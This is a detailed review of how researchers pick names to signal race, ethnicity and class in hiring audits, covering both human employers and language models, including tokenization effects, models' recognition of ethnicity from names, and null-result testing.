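When Landgrave and Weller tested this directly by changing Joe to Jose in front of Garcia and Martinez, the share of respondents who thought the man was not a citizen rose by 19 points. They had given their Hispanic constituents English first names because the constituents were asking for help registering to vote, and non-citizens can't vote in federal elections. Even with those first names, between 35% and 48% of respondents took each of the four men for an immigrant, compared with 10% to 22% for the White names. In a hiring audit, an employer might turn down Jose Garcia out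 of worry about a work permit, and the auditor would record a penalty for being Hispanic.

Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, built a larger database of separate first names and surnames. It has ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. The ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. An auditor who uses only one name per group may therefore be testing a trait that most names in the group don't share. Elder and Hayes also repeated an experiment by the political scientist Christopher DeSante to show how much the choice of names matters.

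Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most also strongly signal age, and that people more often read older-sounding names as White than as Black. People's guesses were often far from the real average age of those with the name, so an auditor can't rely on birth records to match applicants on perceived age.

An auditor who wants to isolate race can use ratings like these to choose Black, White and Hispanic names that are rated similarly for education, income and citizenship. *Selecting Names for Experiments on Ethnic Discrimination* (Baert, Lippens and Van Borm, 2022) provides 56 names for six ethnic groups in the United States, already matched to signal a similar social class. An auditor who thinks that assumptions about class are part of the discrimination can instead let the ratings differ and report them with the results.

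All of these raters lived in the United States, and their answers don't show how people in other countries, or language models, read the same names.

### Race and class in the same name

Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded there was little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names on the résumés. Their test relied on birth records showing the education of mothers who gave their children those names. Employers don't have those records, however, and react to what they imagine about an applicant named Lakisha, which may be wrong.

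Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, combined five surveys of what people infer from names, covering 11,530 respondents and 1,000 full names. In the first three surveys, respondents guessed a person's income and highest level of education. They ranked White and Asian names highest, then Black names, then Hispanic names. These surveys asked about race first, which may have brought stereotypes to mind, but the fourth asked only about social class and found the same order for White, Black and Hispanic names. On average, respondents placed people with White names between middle and upper class, and people with Black names between middle and working class. Most of the Black names ranked below most of the White ones, though there were exceptions in both groups.

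Résumés state the applicant's education, so the fifth survey tested whether names still affect perceived social class when education is known. Respondents read one sentence that gave a person's Black or White name and their education, which was high school, a state university degree or a degree from the Ivy League (a group of eight elite private universities). They then chose the person's social class. They put people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names when the education given was high school or a state university degree. The gap was much smaller for Ivy League degrees, but it did not close.

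A real résumé has more on it than a degree. Employers are also not asked to think about the applicant's class, as Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge. They cite earlier studies in which signals of class did not seem to influence the people tested. Their surveys show that Americans associate Black names with a lower class, but they do not show that employers act on that association.

Landgrave and Weller have some evidence that officials act on it. They emailed 4,460 state legislators in October 2018 under twelve names, and compared the reply rates with the ratings of the names. When the share of raters who saw a name as low-status was 10 points higher, legislators answered about 3 percentage points fewer of the emails, and the relationship was much the same after adjusting for perceived race. With only twelve names, one or two unusual ones could have produced this. The ratings do show that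 names can be equally Black and differ in class. About 85% of raters took both Tyreke Brown and Jamal Gaines to be Black, but 20% thought that Brown was working class, compared with 45% for Gaines. (Counting "lower middle class" as well, the figures are 48% and 58%.)

An auditor can raise the perceived class of a Black applicant by choosing a different first name. *Signaling Class* (Gaddis, 2023) found that the social background of the mothers who choose a name strongly affects the perceived class of Black names, but only slightly affects that of White names. Part of this difference may arise because many readers don't realize that a name like Jalen is Black, and so don't apply their assumptions about Black people to the applicant.

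### Is a name gap a race gap?

Suppose an employer calls back Emily Walsh but not Lakisha Washington. Critics of name-based audits can argue that the employer may have rejected Washington because her name suggested a poor background, and would have rejected a White applicant whose name suggested the same. In that case, the callback gap overstates the effect of race.

The usual reply is that employers also encounter race and perceived class together outside the experiment. A real applicant named Lakisha can't separate her race from the other things her name suggests, and if the name makes employers think she is poor, she loses the job all the same. Crabtree and colleagues add that if an employer assumes from an applicant's race that she is poor, the assumption is one of the ways racial discrimination works. Matching the names on perceived class would then remove part of what the auditor set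 out to measure. They don't think either view is right for every study, and they advise researchers to decide beforehand which effect they want to estimate.

The reply is convincing for assumptions that employers make about Black applicants in general, but weaker for assumptions they make from a particular first name. If employers reject DaQuan because they associate the name with poverty, a Black applicant called Jabari, a name that better-educated mothers tend to choose, might not have the same problem. The many Black applicants whose first names are not distinctive might not have it either.

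The experiment by Abel and Burger gives some idea of how much of the gap these assumptions explain. Their 1,500 respondents, more than half of whom had been involved in hiring, chose between pairs of real workers who had transcribed receipts, and earned a bonus for picking the more productive one. Respondents were 29.6 percentage points less likely to hire a worker they perceived as Black than one they perceived as White. Adjusting for their beliefs about the workers' age, education, productivity and traits such as responsibility reduced the gap to 13.1 points, so more than half of it was associated with those beliefs. Excluding the distinctively Black names gave similar results, which suggests that names like Lakisha do not fully explain the gap.

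Respondents also overestimated the productivity gap between Black and White workers, expecting 25% when the gap on this task was 9%. An employer who acts on such a belief is still discriminating, even if they have no dislike of Black people. But choosing someone to transcribe receipts is very different from reading a full application, and beliefs could explain quite a different share of the discrimination when employers read applications.

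An auditor can partly separate the signals of race and class by varying both. Crabtree and colleagues suggest crossing race with a signal of class, such as education or income, so that Black and White applicants appear at each level. This requires a larger sample, which is much harder to get from employers than from a language model.

### An audit that signalled race by surname

In *Race and gender effects on employer interest in job applicants*, Darolia, Koedel and colleagues (2016) sent nearly 9,000 fictitious résumés to employers in seven American cities, using names chosen to convey race and gender without a strong hint of class. They found little evidence that employers preferred any racial group or either gender.

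According to the University of Missouri's announcement, *Race and gender may not affect employer interest in resumes* (2016), Black applicants were given the surnames Washington or Jefferson, Hispanic applicants Hernandez or Garcia, and White applicants Anderson or Thompson. The first names signalled only gender. *Study suggests researchers look more closely at connections between names and race* (Wolf, 2017) reports that the Black applicants' first names were Chloe and Ryan, both on Gaddis's list of typically White first names. Gaddis told Wolf that he understood the aim, but that the names could not support a strong conclusion that there was no discrimination.

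His own survey suggests that at most 32% of readers take a White first name with a Black surname to be a Black person's name. At that rate, a callback gap of 3.2 points, as in Boston and Chicago, would shrink to about 1 point. Suppose each of the three groups had 3,000 résumés and about 8% of applicants got a callback, as in Boston and Chicago. A gap would then have to reach about 1.4 points to be statistically significant. An audit of this size would almost never miss a true gap of 3.2 points, but it would miss a gap of 1 point about seven times in ten. The null result for Black applicants is therefore to be expected if employers did not discriminate, but it is also quite likely if they discriminated as much as they had a decade earlier.

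This calculation may be too harsh on the audit, because the 32% is an average over six surnames. Employers may have recognized Washington and Jefferson more often, since these have the highest shares of Black bearers, about 90% and 75%. The researchers also had a good reason to rely on surnames, because a first name like DaQuan would have signaled class as well as race. Their result could even be evidence that employers in earlier audits were reacting to class, although Abel and Burger's finding that the race gap persists without distinctively Black names counts against this. Koedel himself stressed that the data were newer, from 2013 and 2014, and that the labor market keeps changing.

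Gaddis compares the study with two others from about the same time, one of them his own. All three tested how employers value degrees from for-profit colleges, in many of the same cities, but their results on race differed considerably. Only Darolia and colleagues relied on surnames to signal that an applicant was Black, and they found no discrimination. Gaddis notes that the studies differed in other ways too.

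The result for Hispanic applicants is the researchers' best defense, because weak recognition can't easily explain it. In Landgrave and Weller's survey, readers recognized a Hispanic surname after an English first name about four times in five. Yet employers treated these applicants much like the others.

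## What does a language model infer from a name?

A language model's associations with a name come from its training text, such as the news stories, novels and web pages in which people with that name appear, whereas a person's associations come partly from people they have met.

Before the model processes a name, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of Emily, which can be a single token, while Emilee is split into Emi and lee. The model stores a list of numbers for each token, and training adjusts these numbers to reflect the words that tend to occur around the token. A single-token name therefore has its own associations, while the model has to build those of a split name from tokens that also occur in many other words.

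Some of these associations have nothing to do with ethnicity. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) found that models associated the name Donald with Donald Trump, and that the endings they wrote for "Donald is a" were often more negative than average. A model may likewise associate the surnames Washington and Jefferson with the presidents.

### Rare names and split names

Names that are common among White men occur most often in training text. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (2021), Wolfe and Caliskan counted how often 3,757 American first names occurred in copies or approximations of the text used to train four early models. In Wikipedia, the median White man's name occurred 28,455 times and the median Black woman's name 1,566 times. The tokenizer of BERT, a Google model from 2018, encoded 62% of the White men's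 names as single tokens but only 8% of the Black women's.

When the researchers put every name into the same 1,000 sentences, the models' internal representations of rare names also changed less from sentence to sentence than those of common names. The researchers concluded that the models had tied rare names too closely to the few passages in which those names occurred. Wolfe (2022) later reported, in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, a bug in one of the two measurements behind this conclusion. The corrected measurement showed no significant relationship with name frequency.

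Their finding that rarer minority names were closer to unpleasant words is also fragile. In BERT, the correlation between a name's frequency and its pleasantness was 0.49 with one list of pleasant and unpleasant words, but about zero with a shorter list. In GPT-2, it was about zero with both lists.

An auditor needs to know whether a model treats names differently because of the group they suggest or because of how it splits them into tokens. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the two with 686 first names, sorted by race, gender and number of tokens. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the person's name shouldn't affect the answer. For each name, they counted how often the model chose wrong answers containing a given word. BERT, for example, chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457 when the person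 was called Nichelle.

Over many words, these counts give each name a profile. An and Rudinger then tested whether they could tell two sets of names apart from their profiles alone. Guessing would be right about half the time, but for most pairs of sets their accuracy was close to 100%. Accuracy was high for Black and White women's names with the same number of tokens, and for Black women's names that differed only in the number of tokens. So the profiles varied with both race and number of tokens, though less clearly in two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The profiles don't show which names a model would favor in a hiring decision. Rarer names also tend to have more tokens, so some of the apparent effect of tokens may come from rarity.

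These are all old models, but current tokenizers still divide names unequally. Nayeem and Rafiei ran nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter file through twelve of them, and only 4,052 were a single token in all twelve. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47% of the White names, 46% of the Asian names and 18% of the Black names were a single token in at least one tokenizer. The share ranged from 12% for Black women's names to 65% for White men's. A difference between Black and White names remained after the researchers adjusted for each name's length and how many voters had it.

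They then matched 200 pairs of names on race, gender, length and frequency among voters. One name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three. In three small open models, they measured how likely the model was, partway through its processing, to describe the person with favorable or unfavorable adjectives. In a hiring context, the favorable adjectives were about 2 percentage points more likely for the single-token names, but by the end of the processing this gap had reversed. Splitting a name into several tokens is therefore associated with a difference inside the model, but an auditor can't assume that it hurts the applicant. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that the splitting causes the difference, because they couldn't measure how often each name occurred in the training text.

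These three studies tested only first names. With surnames, the problem may sometimes affect the White applicants more. Tokenizers probably split Stoltzfus and Hershberger, from Kline, Rose and Walters's White list, into several tokens, while Washington and Jefferson are probably single tokens. The simplest safeguard is to include both common and rare names for every group and check whether their scores differ within the group. If they do, an auditor should be cautious about attributing a gap between groups to race.

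### Asking the model for the ethnicity

Most auditors check recognition by asking the model which group each name belongs to, and models are fairly good at this. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested six models on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had reported their own race. The best result was 84.7% correct, compared with 68.2% for the standard method, which combines surname and address. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that accuracy held up for invented names that appear in no voter file, which suggests that the models were not just recalling memorized voter files.

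*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) includes such a check in its audit of eight AI platforms, among them ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Webster wrote three résumés, for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention, and submitted each under 18 names, three men's and three women's for each of three groups (Black, Hispanic and White). Webster then asked every model to infer the gender and ethnicity behind each name, and all of them answered as intended.

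So if one of these models gives two groups equal scores, weak recognition is unlikely to be the reason. Webster claims only that the models detected the signal. Evidence that real people with these names belong to the intended groups has to come from other sources, in this case census and voter data.

The check mentions ethnicity, so a model may infer it from a name there but not when asked to rate a finance director. A one-word answer also doesn't show how confident the model is, just as recognition rates don't show how confident people are. Asking for a probability would help.

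A model that correctly identifies the ethnicity associated with a name may also make inferences about class, age or immigration. In some countries, such as Chile, the surname itself signals social status. Webster therefore interprets the results as responses to everything a name conveys, not to race alone.

A failed check is even harder to interpret, because the model may have refused to answer. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked three models for the race of about 18,000 North Carolina voters. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled only half of the voters but got 89% of those right. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 91% and got 79% of those right, and the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B labeled 96% and got 74% right. If missing answers count as errors, Haiku drops from the most accurate of the three to the least accurate, at 45%.

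Haiku did not label 75% of the Black voters and 68% of the White ones, but only 29% of the Asian and 18% of the Hispanic voters. It answered "Unknown" more often than it explicitly refused. It labeled fewer names when given only part of the name: 54% of full names, 29% of surnames alone and 10% of first names alone. But it also labeled fewer when the prompt included the voter's county, which should have made the task easier. With one wording of the question, it refused 99% of the time. Pipal and colleagues suggest that a request draws more refusals when it looks like a question about an identifiable person.

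Most of these voters have ordinary names that an auditor wouldn't choose, so models should identify race more accurately from the names in an audit. Refusals are still a problem, because a name may affect how a model scores an application even if the model refuses to state the applicant's race. An auditor should therefore try several wordings and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Dropping every name the model doesn't label is also risky, because it changes who is on the list. The Black voters whom Haiku classified as "Unknown" were 55 years old on average, compared with 50 for all Black voters in the sample. The filtered list would therefore overrepresent the names of younger Black people.

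### Names and presumed cultures

Auditors usually ask the model to choose from a few American categories, but a model can infer much more. Dasanaike also had models infer religious sect from Lebanese voter records and caste from Indian land records. They were right 64% of the time for sect and 74% for caste.

Models infer a user's culture from a name even when nobody asks them to. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked models for advice while mentioning the user's first name, using 900 names from 30 countries. The models often adapted their suggestions to the culture they presumed from the name, strongly for names from some countries and only weakly for names from others. This is better evidence of spontaneous inference than a recognition check, because the question wasn't about the user's background. But the task differs from hiring, where there is no obvious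 reason to adapt an answer to the applicant's culture.

Pawar and colleagues warn that such presumptions can be wrong and can flatten people's identities. Many names are common in several countries. A woman called Maria could be from Brazil, Poland or the Philippines, so a model that assumes one of these countries will be wrong about many Marias. In an audit, the model may assume an applicant is foreign when the auditor only meant to signal an ethnic group within the country.

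The first name can alter this impression even when the surname signals the group. *Name of Thrones*, a study of how models rank students by status, found that models ranked East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls, higher when they had a Western first name. An English first name also made people with Asian surnames seem less foreign to American raters. An auditor who gives all the Asian applicants English first names may therefore find a smaller penalty than one who doesn't.

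### Which of two names a model picks

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (*Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, October 2026) tried to separate several things that a name signals at once. They gave small open models a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which of two first names fitted better. They used 30 sentences and collected 300,000 answers. The names were among the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s, according to the Social Security Administration. Half of the comparisons paired names of the same gender from different decades, and the other half paired a man's and a woman's name from the same decade.

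They analyzed the answers with a regression, which estimates the influence of each attribute while holding the others constant. In simplified form, for one attribute:

log-odds of picking the second name = a + b × (second name's value − first name's value) + c × (sum of the two values) + sentence effect

The odds are the probability of picking the second name divided by the probability of picking the first. The constant a measures the effect of order, and is negative if the model favors whichever name comes first. The coefficient b measures the preference for the attribute, such as being a man's name. The coefficient c allows for pairs in which both names have the attribute. The full regression has separate coefficients b and c for each of four attributes: gender, age, popularity and race.

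The table converts a into the odds of picking the first name. The other columns give b, and a positive number means the model favors names with that attribute.

| Model | Odds of picking the first name | Male | Older | Popular | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 22 to 1 | −0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11 to 1 | −0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8 to 1 | −0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
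| Mistral 7B | 3.3 to 1 | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 to 1 | −0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

The order of the names has by far the strongest influence. For Qwen, coming first multiplies a name's odds by about 11, while a coefficient of 0.19 multiplies them by only about 1.2. Bhetwal and colleagues randomized the order, so it doesn't distort their other estimates. But an auditor who always listed the White applicant first would find a very large bias that had nothing to do with race.

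The paper ranks gender next after order, followed by age, popularity and race, and concludes that models prefer names that are female, older, popular and White. However, the preference for White names appears in only three of the five models, and the coefficient is slightly negative in the other two. The ranking is also questionable because it compares coefficients for different kinds of attribute, such as gender, which has only two values in the experiment, and popularity, which varies by degree. It is unclear which models produced the numbers, since the description of the experiment lists smaller versions of Llama and Gemma than the results do.

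The age result depends on the sentences. One is about a person who has just celebrated a 45th birthday. A name from the 1980s is the better guess there, so choosing it is good reasoning rather than bias.

The models also had to pick one of the names. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed models to tie candidates who differed only in name, the models did so every time. A forced choice can detect a preference too weak to show up otherwise, but it exaggerates how much the preference would matter to an employer who can interview both people. Bhetwal and colleagues acknowledge that their task is contrived and that the names they used are all American. They suggest a résumé experiment as the next step.

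For anyone building a name list, the most useful finding is the effect of popularity. All five models favored popular names, though Llama only barely, and distinctively Black names are often less popular than White ones. If an audit doesn't match names on popularity, a preference for popular names could look like a preference for White applicants. The number of tokens in a name made no visible difference, and the researchers left it out of the regression. But every name was among the 500 most popular of its decade, so this is weak evidence about the rare names that tokenizers are most likely to split.

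### Names chosen with a model's help

Some auditors let a model help choose the names. Chasalow and colleagues asked one to write a list of Asian surnames. For their trust game, Wei and colleagues started from real names and kept those that a model linked most clearly to each group.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, chose first names by embedding distance. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Törnberg took the 1,000 most frequent names for each group from Rosenman and colleagues' voter tables and compared each name with phrases such as "Black American community" or "Arab person". The score for each name was:

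distinctiveness = similarity to the intended group's phrases − highest similarity to any other group's phrases

After further filtering, Törnberg kept the 20 highest-scoring men's names and the 20 highest-scoring women's names for each of five groups. The list of Black names includes Tyrone and Shaniqua, but also Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which were fashionable about a century ago. The Arab list includes Fatima and Ahmad, but also Arlene, the French name Alain and the Indian name Rajesh. The voter tables have no Arab category, so Törnberg used the embedding model to find Arab names among those classed as "Other", and these three remained despite extra tests meant to exclude South Asian names.

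Törnberg put the names into short self-introductions and had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about the person, including whether they were hireable. Each gap below is the minority group's rate of "yes" answers minus the White group's, so a positive number favors the minority group.

| Names | Average hireability gap, in points | Models with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | +7.6 | 19 of 19 |
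| Black | +3.1 | 19 of 19 |
| Asian | +3.0 | 17 of 19 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | 7 of 19 |

Bertrand and Mullainathan found the opposite among employers, at least for Black names. The gap for Arab names was statistically significant in 12 models, but the gap for Black names wasn't significant in any single model. There was no consistent gap for Hispanic names, so the claim in the study's abstract that models systematically favor minority-named applicants is too strong.

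Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models to avoid discriminating in hiring and overcorrected. The models' other answers fit this explanation, since most of the models rated all four minority groups as less self-disciplined than White people, by 6 points on average for Black names. But the experiment didn't compare models before and after such training, so the explanation is a plausible guess.

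The agreement among the 19 models is less reassuring because they all saw the same names. If the Black list happens to suggest older people, or the Arab list contains an Indian name, this could push all the models in the same direction. The introductions also contained almost nothing relevant to a job. One reads, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." A model judging from this whether someone is hireable may rely on the name much more than it would with a full résumé.

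The advantage of choosing names through a model is that weak recognition is unlikely to hide an effect. But a later recognition check becomes nearly useless, since the names were selected because a model linked them to the group. The method also favors people whose names fit the model's associations with their group. If the model reacts more strongly to such names, the audit will overstate the gap for everyone else in the group. Mistakes are also harder to catch, since an auditor who relies on the model's output has no independent reason to question a choice such as Rajesh.

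Törnberg's method is only partly circular, because the names came from real voters and the embedding model wasn't one of the 19 models tested. But OpenAI made both the embedding model and eight of the 19, and the other 11 were probably trained on much of the same public text.

It would be safer to choose the names from population data or human ratings, then test whether the model links each one to the intended group, and keep even the names that fail. The auditor can then report the gap for the whole list, which is closer to what a range of real applicants would experience, and the gap for only the names that pass, which better measures how the model responds when the signal is clear.

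## How much does an audit's result depend on the names?

Audits that use American names have produced conflicting results about which applicants language models favor. The names could be part of the reason, since research teams often use different lists. But the teams also tested different models on different tasks, so their results alone can't show how much the names contributed. Studies that changed only the names are more informative.

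### Audits that point in different directions

*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) had five models write more than two million emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. The prompt gave a first name, and often a job title and a level of qualification, but left the model to choose the outcome. Each combination of gender and group (White, Black or Hispanic) had 50 names. Acceptance rates for the most and least successful combinations differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

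Hispanic men's names did worst overall in only three of the five models that An and colleagues tested, although the researchers report that these names did worst throughout. In Mistral 7B, White women's names did slightly worse than Hispanic men's, and Black women's names did best.

Other audits from 2024 also produced conflicting results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used embedding models to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description, and résumés with White names often ranked above those with Black names. In Gaebler and colleagues' applications for teaching jobs, models instead favored women and minority applicants. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, as Vohra and Ravikiran summarize it, models favored some groups when choosing between candidates but penalized the same groups when setting salaries one candidate at a time.

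More recently, Bone and colleagues had ten open models choose between two applicants, varying one applicant's name and graduation date. Most of the models tended to favor Black, female and younger applicants. Age had the largest effect, with a penalty of 1.2 to 12.7 points for older applicants.

Bone and colleagues also tested each model before post-training, the stage that turns a system that continues text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma 3 was 7.1 points less likely to choose an applicant with a Black name, and Granite 4 was 6.5 points less likely. Afterward, Gemma 3 was 0.2 points less likely and Granite 4 was 1.0 point more likely. The names were the same both times, so the change must come from the training. Gao and colleagues also found that the gap reversed direction between older and newer models. Some of the disagreement between audits therefore comes from differences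 between models, and would remain if every auditor used the same list of names.

### Swapping names within a group

If a model reacts only to the group a name suggests, swapping one White woman's name for another should change very little. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* with four embedding models that ranked résumés against job postings. They used 100 first names for each of four groups (Black women, Black men, White women and White men) and gave every applicant the surname Williams.

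One study took the top five résumés for each job posting, changed the names on them, and checked whether they still ranked in the top five. Almost half dropped out when the new name suggested a different race or gender, but a similar share dropped out when the new name came from the same group and was about as common in a large collection of training text. In a model made by Mistral, replacing the line breaks with spaces also displaced 73% of the top five.

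Some of this is unavoidable, because a résumé near the top of a close ranking is often there partly because of small details, and changing any of them is more likely to lower its rank than to raise it. A difference between the two directions of a swap is better evidence of a group effect. In Mistral's model, 63% of the top five dropped out when a man's name became a woman's, compared with 28% when a woman's name became a man's. In the other three models, changing a White name to a Black one displaced more résumés than the reverse. So the group mattered, but individual names mattered enough that an audit with only a few of them could easily have confused the two effects.

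Nghiem and colleagues found similar instability in written evaluations. They had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. Two models then scored each applicant from 1 to 10. When these two models were given the résumé itself, some racial groups consistently scored higher than others.

When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, the consistent differences disappeared, but its scores for the same résumé under eight names varied more. They differed by at least two points for 14.0% of the applications, compared with 5.4% when it read the résumé. An audit that compared only group averages would have missed this variation.

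However, the names caused only some of this instability. Nghiem and colleagues ran every prompt twice and measured the tone of the fourth sentence each time. In 72 to 88% of the cases where changing the name shifted the tone unusually far, rerunning the prompt with the same name also did. The tone for these applications was unstable even when the name stayed the same, so an auditor who hadn't repeated the prompts would have attributed the shifts to the names.

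### Three lists that agree almost perfectly

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared whole name lists. The experiment used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for advice about a medical symptom, a starting salary or a legal problem. The three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2) had to answer with "yes", "no" or a number. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

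The researchers signaled race in four ways: with a first name in a short note above the question, with an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male", with an earlier conversation by a real user from the group, or by rewriting the question in African American English. They took the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race (Black or White) and gender from each of three sources: Tzioumis's mortgage data, Rosenman and colleagues' voter files, and Elder and Hayes's ratings.

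The three lists share few names, and they suggest quite different people. The Black names from the mortgage data include Bessie, Mable and Roosevelt, which sound elderly, while those from the voter files include Jamarion and Tyquan. The list based on ratings has Darnell and Latoya, but also Leticia and Noemi, which are more often Hispanic names. The White names from the voter files include Yitzchok and Boruch, which are used mainly by Orthodox Jews, while those from the ratings include Bill, Greg and Todd. Choosing the most distinctive first names can therefore select unusual communities, just as a high cut-off does with surnames.

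For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue. They then calculated the correlation r between the shifts that two cues caused across all the questions. If both cues move the same questions in the same direction by proportional amounts, r is 1.

| Comparison | Average r |
|---|---|
| Same race, two different name lists | 0.99 |
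| Same race, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same race, dialect and the other cues | 0.49 |
| Black names and White names | 0.99 |

Answers for Black and White names agree with each other as closely as answers from different lists do, so the agreement between lists is not evidence that they measure race or that auditors can use any list. Most likely, adding any name shifts the answers in much the same way. Bessie and Jamarion differ in age and probably in class, and a model that reacted strongly to who the user was would be unlikely to treat them so similarly.

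A high correlation between the results for Black and White names doesn't show equal treatment either. The invented figures below are changes in a recommended salary, in dollars, after a name is added to the prompt.

| Question | Black names, list 1 | Black names, list 2 | White names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2,000 | +2,100 | +2,500 |
| B | −1,000 | −900 | −500 |
| C | +500 | +400 | +1,000 |

The two Black lists correlate at above 0.99. List 1 and the White names correlate perfectly, even though users with White names are told to ask for $500 more every time. Correlation ignores a constant difference, so an auditor has to compare the answers themselves to find bias. Tonneau and colleagues also did this, and when they used names, the average answers for Black and White users were close to equal.

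Other cues often gave a different result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue clearly favored Black users and at least one clearly favored White users. Results for dialect and earlier conversations differed most often from those for the majority of cues, while results for names rarely did. The majority isn't necessarily right, but Tonneau and colleagues have good reason to advise auditors to test several cues and report each one separately, and a second list of names is a weak substitute for a second kind of cue.

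### Names that models seldom read as Black

Names may have had a small effect partly because the models rarely identified the intended race from them. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts again and asked whether the user was Black or White, with "Unknown" as a third option. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black".

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
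|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo 2 answered "White" to almost everything except the explicit statements. These rates are far below those in most recognition checks. In Webster's audit, for example, every model inferred the intended ethnicity from every name. But Webster used full names and asked about the names themselves, while the prompts here placed a first name above a question about weight loss or overtime pay. A model can evidently identify what a name suggests when asked about it, yet make little use of that when the question is about something else.

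The models' guesses about a user's race predicted their advice better than the race the researchers had intended. In the salary task, the difference between users a model took to be Black and those it took to be White was about $340 to $1,240, depending on the model. The difference between users with Black and White cues was about $150 to $240 once the analysis accounted for the model's guess. If a model recognizes only one name in ten, the gap shrinks to about a tenth of its size.

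These were requests for advice, and a model screening applicants may attend more to a name at the top of a résumé. Still, the low rates suggest that asking about names in isolation is not enough to check recognition. An auditor can repeat the check with the complete application in the prompt.

### What a null result excludes

An audit that finds no gap is useful only if it could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran took more care over this than most. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. They used twelve profiles per field and 40 full names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. When the models judged one applicant at a time, every profile appeared under every name, so no group had stronger applications than another.

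Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in three fields and three formats (a rating, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking). At the usual 5% threshold, about two comparisons would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the differences was statistically significant after the correction.

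In hiring, the result closest to significance was that Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names on a scale from 1 to 5 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092). It would have been significant if it had been the only test. In the yes-or-no format, where the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, the callback gap was about 0.2 percentage points, and the interval excluded gaps much above 0.5.

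A result that isn't significant may only mean that the study was too small. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out a gap of a certain size. The researcher chooses that size, called the margin, beforehand and checks whether the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within it. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk (2026), who found gaps of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions when models allocated charitable aid.

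| Black–White comparison in hiring | Estimate | Largest gap the data allow | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 points | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| Ranking, 150 sets of four applicants | +0.03 positions | 0.174 | 0.067 |
| Ranking, 750 sets of four applicants | +0.008 positions | 0.052 | 0.067 |

The rating passed narrowly. The ranking failed at first. After seeing that first estimate, the researchers decided to add 600 sets, and the ranking then passed. For rankings, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a gap of the size Lukk found.

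They also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to test whether the analysis would detect them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It estimated a gap of 0.10 at 0.08, but with an interval that included zero. The audit would therefore have detected a large bias in triage but could have missed one of the size in dispute.

The null result rules out a large effect of these names on these models in hiring, but not a slight preference for Black names, which the ratings weakly suggest. The equivalence margins come from an earlier study and don't show how large a gap would harm an applicant. The equivalence tests cover only Black and White applicants, and the null result may not extend to other cues or longer résumés. If the models only weakly associated the names with race, that could also have hidden a gap.

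### The order of the list and signs of a test

The order of the applicants affected the rankings at least as much as race seemed to. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between groups in any field was 0.049. The intervals are too wide to be sure that order matters more.

When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions as a check, Black applicants scored 0.32 points lower than White ones, about seven times the original difference and in the opposite direction. The schedule that assigned names to applications had caused this gap by giving the Black names weaker applications. The gap disappeared when they used a balanced schedule.

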